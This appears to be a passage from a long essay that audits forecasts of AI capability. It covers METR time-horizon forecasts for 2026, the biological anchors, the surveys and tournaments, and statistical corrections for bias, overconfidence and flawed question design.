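METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

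If a work week means 40 hours, the result is at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and just below the 60th percentile of the combined version. A miss of that size is ordinary for one question. Her revised guess of over 100 hours now looks further off, unless METR measures a much stronger model before the year ends. Like the people who forecast FrontierMath scores just after o3, she may have updated in the right direction but too far. Comparing her guess with METR's measurement is a little unfair, because she was guessing at AI's true horizon and doubted that METR could measure it.

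The change of test also made the January forecast look slightly worse than it was. Cotra started from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours on version 1.0, so a median of 24 hours meant fivefold growth. The same model's time horizon was 5.3 hours on version 1.1, and fivefold growth from there gives about 27 hours. This conversion uses only one model, and METR added longer tasks in November, but it suggests that the new scale explains only a small part of the error.

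### What a long horizon doesn't mean

We can infer little about most jobs from even a correct forecast of METR's time horizon. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that METR's human testers had never seen the code before. He says people who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. A 40-hour task in METR's test could then take an employee who knows the code half a day.

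METR's November update also included work that requires judgement, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) goes further and argues that popular extrapolations are badly wrong about real work. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The same gap between test results and useful work misled forecasters about experienced programmers. It doesn't affect how Cotra's forecast is graded, because that forecast was about METR's test.

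### LEAP's forecast of the 80% horizon

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

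The survey opened 255 days before the end of the year. Continuing the three growth rates from 1.5 hours gives:

| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 212 days | 3.5 hours |
| 118 days | 6.7 hours |
| 3.5 months | 7.9 hours |

The median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters almost exactly match an extrapolation at the slowest rate. Panellists may not have reasoned this way, but their forecasts imply the rate that Cotra had publicly blamed for her own error in March. They had less excuse than she did because they had seen more of 2026.

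The 1.5-hour starting figure may also have misled the panellists. METR says it can publish a measurement long after a model's release, so its record isn't always up to date. If the true starting point was already about three hours, the panellists may have been right about later growth and still given a number that was far too low.

The experts' longer-term forecast is stranger, with a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so they apparently expected the doubling time to lengthen from seven months to around three years. A shortage of computing power, for example, could justify predicting such a slowdown, but the experts' two medians may also just come from people answering each question separately. The superforecasters said 2028, so on this question they expected faster progress than the experts, unlike in the 2022 tournament.

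### Cotra's ten other predictions

Cotra's January forecasts also covered five kinds of task outside METR's test. For each, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. On Planned Obsolescence, she scored them as of 13 August, with help from two AI models:

| | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
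|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not yet |
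| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference: arguable |

She judged that AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, slightly ahead in games and roughly on track in logistics and video.

The number of successes gives only weak support to her overall estimate that tasks were falling 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities add up to

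5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

tasks by the end of the year. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by mid-August, so an even pace would have meant three. AI had clearly done two, or four if one counts the visual novel and the mathematics paper. Her estimate depends more on how easily AI managed some of the tasks, which is harder to check. The ten tasks do show that her errors varied by subject.

Cotra also notes that she picked these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. A longer list with more vaguely defined work might have shown less progress.

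### A backtest on many benchmarks

Time horizons come from METR's tasks alone, so the change in growth rate could be peculiar to them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, provides a check by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from 1,324 scores.

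Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, which makes a forecast using only the data available at an earlier date. A straight line through the best models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They think this was because companies then began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the worst possible starting date, so the backtest doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

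They estimated that the trend changed in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, nearly twice as fast. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizons, these rates correspond to doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to the slow and fast rates in METR's data.

The agreement is useful because most of the benchmarks have nothing to do with METR. It isn't conclusive, since the method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If the April date is right, progress sped up before reasoning models appeared, so they can't be the whole explanation.

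### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which led AI 2027 to move its dates earlier, suggests a further acceleration. METR estimated that the pace had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which was already the fast period in Epoch AI's data.

The published evidence rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that its slope increased about 1.9 times when the data include unreleased models. He concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well.

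The difference between a one-time jump and a lasting speedup matters more in longer forecasts. Suppose a jump adds six months of progress and the old pace then resumes. After two years, AI will have made 30 months of progress, measured at the old pace. If the pace has doubled instead, it will have made 48 months of progress.

Few people seem to have expected the result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, but he published his account after the assessment.

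Public time horizons don't yet show that the pace has doubled. If the doubling time had fallen from 118 days to 59 when Opus 4.5 came out, the horizon would have reached nearly 400 hours a year later, or about ten work weeks. Unreleased models may explain some of the gap between that figure and the public horizons. The estimate also covers only Anthropic, whereas GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model.

A twofold rise on a capability index also doesn't necessarily halve the doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. All the systems that matter for the 2026 forecast were well past 30 minutes,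 so this can't explain their rapid growth, but it is a reason not to treat every doubling as an equal step.

### Wrong structure or wrong slope?

Cotra's January forecast missed mostly because it assumed the wrong growth rate. Growth from about 5 hours to about 40 in a year implies a doubling time of around four months, close to the 118-day rate that METR had published in 2025. A steady exponential would have worked well if she had fitted it to the right years. The LEAP panel's median forecast has the same fault.

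The structural error was to assume that one growth rate could describe the whole period since 2019. The rate changed in about 2024, so a line fitted to the whole period gives a rate that no longer applies. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would have needed to foresee the cause of the change, but by January 2026 the change was well over a year old and visible in the data, so a forecaster could use the newer rate without knowing the cause.

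The next forecast may need a different structure, because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model includes this feedback, divides it into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), he concludes that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back. If the whole loop is strong enough, each doubling will come sooner than the last, and a model with a constant doubling time will be wrong.

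Cotra suggests that measured horizons could also rise sharply above the trend without a matching gain in ability. People usually divide a project that takes months into smaller jobs. Once AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might manage much longer projects by dividing the work in the same way. She doubts this will fully work, since workers often need to understand the whole project.

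One more year of data may not show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. A time horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 400 hours after a year. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, it would reach about 580 hours. The average doubling times over the year would be 3.6 and 3.1 months, a difference of about 13%, which is hardly more than a change in the analysis can produce.

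## The kinds of error found, and the correction each calls for

The eight cases differ in the direction of the miss and in its most likely cause:

| Case | Direction of the miss | Main kind of error | Main evidence | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU contest, 2021 to 2023 | Expected too little | Wrong structure for MATH, wrong parameter for MMLU | Larger models alone would have reached about 10% on MATH, and other methods supplied the rest | Fairly sure for MATH, less so for MMLU |
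| 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Expected too little of AI | Bias, probably from a wrong structure | All four AI results beat the superforecasters' medians, and teams wrote that progress might slow | Moderately sure for superforecasters, unsure for AI experts |
| Mathematics milestones | Mostly expected too little | Mixed | Forecasters moved the Riemann date by over 20 years within a year, but contract rules also distorted prices | Unsure, because prices come without reasons |
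| Surveys of AI researchers | Too much in games, too little in language and mathematics | Wrong structure, plus elicitation faults | The total was nearly right, but the total for each group of tasks was wrong | Fairly sure |
| Biological anchors | Probably expected too little | Wrong parameter | Algorithms improved about 3 times a year, against a forecast of 1.3 | Fairly sure about the input, unsure about the date |
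| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Close overall, with misses both ways | Elicitation faults | Outdated starting figures explain about half of two large misses | Moderately sure |
| AI 2027, METR's programmers and driverless cars | Expected too much | Wrong parameter for AI 2027, wrong structure for the others | Forecasters left out checking, or treated rare failures as a small remaining job | Moderately sure |
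| METR's time horizon for 2026 | Expected too little | Wrong parameter | A growth rate that METR had already published would have come close | Moderately sure |

Overconfidence made several misses worse, including those on MATH, the Olympiad and AI companies' revenue, but it is not the main error in any row. Some overconfidence may have gone undetected, because most of the cases cover few questions and give mainly group medians.

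### Shared causes and selected cases

The table contains less evidence than eight separate cases would. The MATH contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2022 survey of AI researchers all ran into the same burst of progress in language models. OpenAI's early o3 score on SWE-bench misled both AI Digest's respondents and AI 2027's authors. Cotra's own forecasts appear in three of the cases. If the errors have an average correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the formula for correlated questions gives

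8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 2.6

independent cases.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit because the records were poorly connected. It links each result to its source, so people can check which conclusions depend on a single measurement programme. Forecasters could keep a similar record of their misses, noting which came from the same event or the same bad figure.

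People also write about striking misses more often than about dull successes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and cites MATH, MMLU, ChatGPT and FrontierMath, all cases where AI did better than expected. It also counts Steinhardt's 2023 round as an underestimate, although the MATH result that year was slightly below both his median forecast and Metaculus's. A list of driverless cars, the trial of experienced programmers and carbon capture would suggest the opposite, that results fall short of forecasts.

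Even a complete list of resolved questions can exaggerate how often events come early, because a question about a distant event can have resolved by now only if the event came early. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that six of seven resolved questions about dates had resolved earlier than forecasters expected, five of them before the 25th percentile. Most of the questions concerned distant events, so this is weaker evidence of underestimation than it looks.

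The fairer test includes the questions that are still open:

| Forecast chance of resolving by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

If we take the middle of each probability band, forecasters expected about seven of these eleven events to happen, and four did. If anything, they expected too much on these questions. This reverses the first impression, although the sample is small and leaves out events given less than a 25% chance.

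### Wrong structure: look for missing drivers

A forecaster worried about missing a factor can start by listing everything that might change the result. For MATH in 2021, the list would have included a larger model, as well as more training on mathematics, several attempts at each problem, and written working. For a forecast of how much time AI saves at work, the list should include things that slow people down, such as checking the output.

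The list can help even if the forecaster misjudges most of the items. Steinhardt misjudged most of his in 2022 and still came close to the total gain on MATH, because his errors went in both directions. If he had been too cautious about every item, the list would have given him a false sense of thoroughness.

Forecasters can't list a driver that nobody has thought of, so they also need base rates, meaning how often something similar has happened before. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum useful score within two years of release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Scores on LAMBADA, MATH and FrontierMath all jumped by more than 20 points soon after release. MMLU scores rose more steadily, from about 44% in 2020 to 60% by the end of 2021.

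These five can't supply a reliable base rate, because people tend to remember the benchmarks on which scores rose quickly. A proper count would include every benchmark released in a given year, even those whose scores hardly moved. In 2021 a forecaster could have made a rough count from the charts Steinhardt's group looked at, and used it to decide how much weight to give the possibility of a jump in MATH scores.

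### Why a wider bell curve is the wrong repair

Suppose the forecaster keeps the central estimate of 12.7% for MATH and only widens the range. To put the actual result of 50.3% at the 95th percentile of a bell curve, the spread has to be

(50.3 − 12.7) / 1.645 = 23 points.

That curve puts 29% of the probability below zero, where no score can fall.

The forecaster could instead use two models. One continues the trend in model size and has a centre of 12.7% and a spread of 5 points. The other assumes that somebody finds a better method, and has a centre of 45% and a spread of 15. Here is the result of giving the second model 20% of the weight:

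| Forecast | Chance above 50.3% | Chance below zero | Probability on the single point around 12.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone, spread 5 | Practically none | Under 1% | 8% |
| Widened curve, spread 23 | 5% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Two models, weighted 80% and 20% | 7% | Under 1% | 6.4% |

The two-model forecast gives the actual result more probability than the widened curve does. It also gives almost four times as much probability to 12.7%, the result expected if no better method appeared. Its median is about 14%, close to the original forecast, but its 95th percentile is about 55%.

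One could improve the widened curve by ruling out negative scores and redistributing their 29% probability among the possible scores. The chance of a score above 50.3% would then also be about 7%. But the median would rise to 21%, and readers would still learn little from the forecast about what happens if the trend holds. It would spread the uncertainty evenly, although the forecaster was mainly unsure whether a new method would arrive.

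The weights are illustrative, as are the second model's centre and spread, which are much easier to choose after seeing the result. If the second model were centred on 30% instead of 45%, the two-model forecast would give less than a 2% chance of a score above 50.3%. That is still far better than practically no chance, but the result would have badly surprised a forecaster using it. The weight matters less, since with the original centre, any weight above about 14% on the second model would have put the result inside the 90% interval.

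### Does combining forecasts work?

Taking a group's median forecast greatly improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, though it could not remove a bias that most members shared. More recent evidence comes from a spring 2026 Metaculus comparison of AI forecasting programs, known as bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. A score of zero would match the professionals' combined forecast. The top bot scored −4.5 alone, while combinations of two to ten of the best bots scored around −2.

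Scores began to fall once the team had more than ten bots, and a combination of all 173 was clearly worse. A forecaster should therefore give weight to a few good rival models rather than to every proposed theory. The gain from combining is uncertain, since the main team of bots scored −1.25 with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The questions also ranged from elections to Tesla's deliveries, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of AI capability in particular.

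Averaging can also make forecasts worse. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. For example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and two forecasters, who each see a different toss, estimate the chance of two heads. Each answers 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails, so both are perfectly calibrated. But their average is too cautious whenever at least one of them sees heads. It is 50% only when both tosses were heads and the event has happened, and 25% only when one toss was tails and the event has not happened.

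The forecasters in this example each know something the other doesn't, so they should share their information and update. But at most one of the two MATH models can be right about whether a new method arrives, and neither contains information the other lacks, so averaging suits them much better.

### Wrong parameter: measure, vary and update

If the drivers are right but a number is wrong, the forecaster should use a sensitivity analysis to find which numbers affect the forecast most, then measure those.

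Sarma and colleagues write that modest changes in assumptions about the brain can move the biological anchors date by decades. A simple sensitivity analysis suggests that this depends on the period. While effective compute grows by 2.4 times a year, a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by

1 / log10(2.4) = 2.6 years.

A shift of 20 years would then require an error of more than seven orders of magnitude, which is not a modest error. But if spending and algorithms have reached their limits and only chips improve, by 1.32 times a year, the same tenfold error moves the date by more than eight years. Sarma and colleagues make a stronger case when they recommend that outsiders test influential models this way, since few outsiders have tried to reproduce them.

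The next step is to replace the most important fixed values with ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that estimates of algorithmic progress are highly uncertain because data on training efficiency, new architectures and better ways of running finished models are scarce. It suggests that if progress continues at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less computation by 2030. Over four years, that is a gain of 1.8 to 3.2 times a year. This range is wide even though it covers only fast progress, and Cotra's figure of 1.3 falls below it.

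A growth rate can also change, so its range should include both the recent and long-run rates. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained an average of 0.55 units a year on their common scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that rate gives a score of about 4.4 units by October 2028. Using their faster rate since April 2024 would add another 0.4 units over three years, or about nine months of progress at the average rate. Publishing only one of these scores hides the forecaster's choice of growth rate.

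Ho and colleagues' scale combines many benchmarks, so it keeps working after models reach the top of any single test. They suggest that it could also help forecast scores on benchmarks with few results so far. That would have been useful for MATH in 2021, when the published results came from an old, small model.

Frequent updating limits the damage when the growth rate is still wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes that time horizons double every seven months, but they really double every four. After a year, the forecast is too low by a factor of

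2^(12/4 − 12/7) = 2.4.

If the forecaster starts from a new measurement every three months, each forecast is off by a factor of only 1.25. Four such errors in the same direction would also be a clear sign that the rate needs to change. This works only if the measurements are good, and METR's recent ones had very wide intervals.

Sarma and colleagues propose choosing in advance which events should trigger a review, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Setting triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. A trigger might have led Metaculus forecasters to review the old dates they had left in place for the Riemann hypothesis.

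Direct evidence for these corrections is limited. The 118-day doubling time would have improved Cotra's forecast, but that is obvious only in hindsight. Rerunning the compute models gave an earlier date, which nobody can check yet.

### Overconfidence: widen, practise and recalibrate

When the medians are sound but results fall too far from them on both sides, the right correction is to widen the ranges. A forecaster can use past z-scores to estimate how much wider they should be, as with the invented forecaster Ben, if future questions resemble the old ones.

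People can practise calibration by answering many questions whose answers they soon learn. This is feasible for short-run questions about AI, but there is almost nothing to practise on for long-run ones. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The review could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

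Statistical recalibration leaves the forecaster alone and adjusts the numbers afterwards. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then computes

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

A forecast can be recalibrated by replacing its log-odds with a + b × log-odds, where an analyst chooses a and b to fit past results. A value of b below 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a value above 1 pushes them away. Changing a moves all the probabilities up or down, which corrects bias. With a at zero and b at 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, and the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold becomes about 13%.

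Metaculus improved bots' Brier scores in two quarterly tournaments by applying Platt scaling to their forecasts. The gains were 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both were statistically significant and are useful, but they are modest compared with the average score of about 0.13 across Metaculus questions. They also come from general questions, for which far more past results are available than for AI benchmarks.

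Recalibrating a forecaster who doesn't need it does harm. Suppose events to which someone gives 90% really do happen 90% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.09. If an analyst wrongly reduces those forecasts to 75%, it rises to

0.9 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 0.75² = 0.11.

That loss is larger than the gain Metaculus found on its yes-or-no questions.

Pooling subjects can also hide bias. Across all 69 resolved questions in the Metaculus AI tournament, opposite errors cancelled out, so a single correction fitted to all of them would have changed nothing. Separate corrections for the four subjects would have relied on an average of only 17 questions each, which is few for reliably estimating the two numbers each correction needs.

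### Elicitation faults: repair the question

If the form used to collect forecasts caused the error, the organiser should let people enter any shape of distribution, including one with two peaks. A single bell curve can't express the view that a score will probably stay low but might jump. Changing the forecaster's beliefs won't help in this case.

A forecast's starting figure needs a date, a test version and the name of whoever measured it. Sarma and colleagues note that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report. In 2025 Meta submitted to a public leaderboard a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the released model. A forecast that starts from a developer's score and is resolved by an outside tester's score contains an error separate from any mistake about AI progress.

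Organisers can also check whether each forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Karger and colleagues asked survey respondents for a range of economic growth overall, a range if AI advanced rapidly, and the chance of rapid progress. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for growth in that case, but an overall standard deviation of only 1. The rapid case alone contributes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the variance, which is more than the overall variance of 1, so no forecast for the other cases can make these answers consistent.

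Karger and colleagues had to drop inconsistent answers from this part of their analysis, including 42% of the public's answers and 5% of the superforecasters' on labour force participation in 2050. Some of the inconsistency may come from the curves the researchers fitted, but a form that flagged it immediately would let people correct their answers.

The information displayed on the form can also affect forecasts. Karger and colleagues showed past economic data prominently and think this may have pulled forecasts towards historical growth rates. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots have a similar problem. They usefully require one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, but they also include the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound for most world events but poor advice for predicting the next score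 on a new AI benchmark.

The best evidence so far that such corrections work comes from calculations, such as the estimate that a correct starting score would have halved AI Digest's forecast error on Cybench. Nobody seems to have run two otherwise identical AI surveys at the same time with different starting figures.

### Conditional forecasts show what people disagree about

Asking for forecasts under several scenarios can separate two parts of a causal model. Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists for the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for economic growth in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. They then used the law of total variance to split the variation in forecasts of growth in 2030:

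| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

About 98% of the disagreement between economists, leaving aside each one's own uncertainty, was about what AI would do to the economy, and 2% was about how fast AI would advance. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had instead concluded that people disagree mainly about AI, not economics.

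The 0.3% is so small because these economists expect even rapid progress to change growth only a little. Their median growth forecast was 3.3% in the rapid scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 2.0% in the slow one. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability below 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But raising its probability from 7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth, because growth in that scenario is only about one point higher. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario spanned 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

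A comparison with LEAP supports this. In early 2026, the median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the other survey. Yet the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. Each scenario bundles robots with software, so two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may have different AI in mind. Some apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. The researchers think this effect is small, because most people who departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

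The analysis measures disagreement among the economists, so it can miss errors they share. If nearly all of them underestimate the effect of very capable AI on growth, the analysis will show little disagreement about that effect and make the pace of AI progress seem less important than it is.

Conditional forecasts will be most useful once the outcomes are known. If AI advances rapidly and growth reaches 6%, we can grade the economist's growth forecast for that scenario separately from the probability they gave the scenario. This is like rerunning a climate model with actual emissions, but it also works for forecasters who never wrote down any equations. We don't yet know whether conditional questions make forecasts more accurate, because these questions resolve in 2030.

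Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to use such questions to inform decisions too, for example by asking how a forecast date would change under different levels of investment. That answer is more useful to a government than a single date.

### Correcting for the last miss

After a large miss, the obvious response is to move the next forecast by the same amount. Hypermind's 2022 results show how unreliable this is. Its crowd was 37.6 points too low on MATH and 10.4 too low on MMLU. Adding those amounts to its medians for 2023 gives:

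| | Hypermind's 2023 median | After adding the last miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 101.7% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82.9% | 86.4% |

The rule predicts an impossible score on MATH but gives a much better forecast on MMLU. Forecasters missed on MATH because of new methods, which they had seen by 2023, so their next median forecast already included most of the jump. On MMLU, they were still assuming too little progress. We can sometimes tell from the cause of a miss whether it will recur, but not from its size.

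Correcting for past errors can even make later forecasts worse. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, published in July 2021, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Someone who lowered their forecasts in response would have done so just before the contest in which MATH scores beat everyone's expectations. Three years later, people who had just seen o3's result on FrontierMath raised their forecasts somewhat too far.

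### Should everyone simply expect faster progress?

The case for adjusting all AI forecasts toward faster progress is stronger than these examples suggest. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in the Metaculus tournament, Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament. Todd found superforecasters doing so again in 2026, after they had seen the earlier misses. A repeated error in one direction calls for an adjustment, which forecasters can make without knowing what caused the error.

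But shifting every forecast in the same direction makes some of them worse. In the AI Digest survey, the actual gains on the five benchmarks were between 0.78 and 1.74 times the expected ones. The average error was 28% of the expected gain, and raising every expected gain by 20% would have made it 29%. The shift would have reduced the error on Cybench and OSWorld but increased it on the other three. It would also have worsened the forecasts for programmers and driverless cars.

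The record better fits a narrower rule, which is to raise forecasts for benchmarks and mathematics but not for practical use. This pattern could still be an accident of which questions people asked. In the discussion under the tournament review, Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked how likely forecasters were to underestimate benchmarks again on a comparable set of new questions. New questions are the right test because a pattern found by splitting old data by subject may not hold in new data. The later evidence mostly supports the pattern for superforecasters but is mixed for AI Digest's more optimistic respondents.

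Statisticians deal with this problem by shrinkage, which means correcting for only part of an observed bias. One simple version is

correction = average past error × n / (n + k),

where n is the number of independent questions and k measures how sceptical the forecaster was of any bias beforehand. Take k as 2, which corresponds to expecting biases of around 0.7 spreads in either direction. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament were on average 1.4 spreads above the superforecasters' medians, but they count as only about 1.3 independent questions. The correction is then

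1.4 × 1.3 / 3.3 = 0.55 spreads,

or about two-fifths of the observed error. If four equally correlated questions from a separate period showed the same average error, n would double to 2.6 and the correction would rise to about 0.8 spreads. If the new results fell evenly around the medians instead, the average error would halve and the correction would drop to about 0.4.
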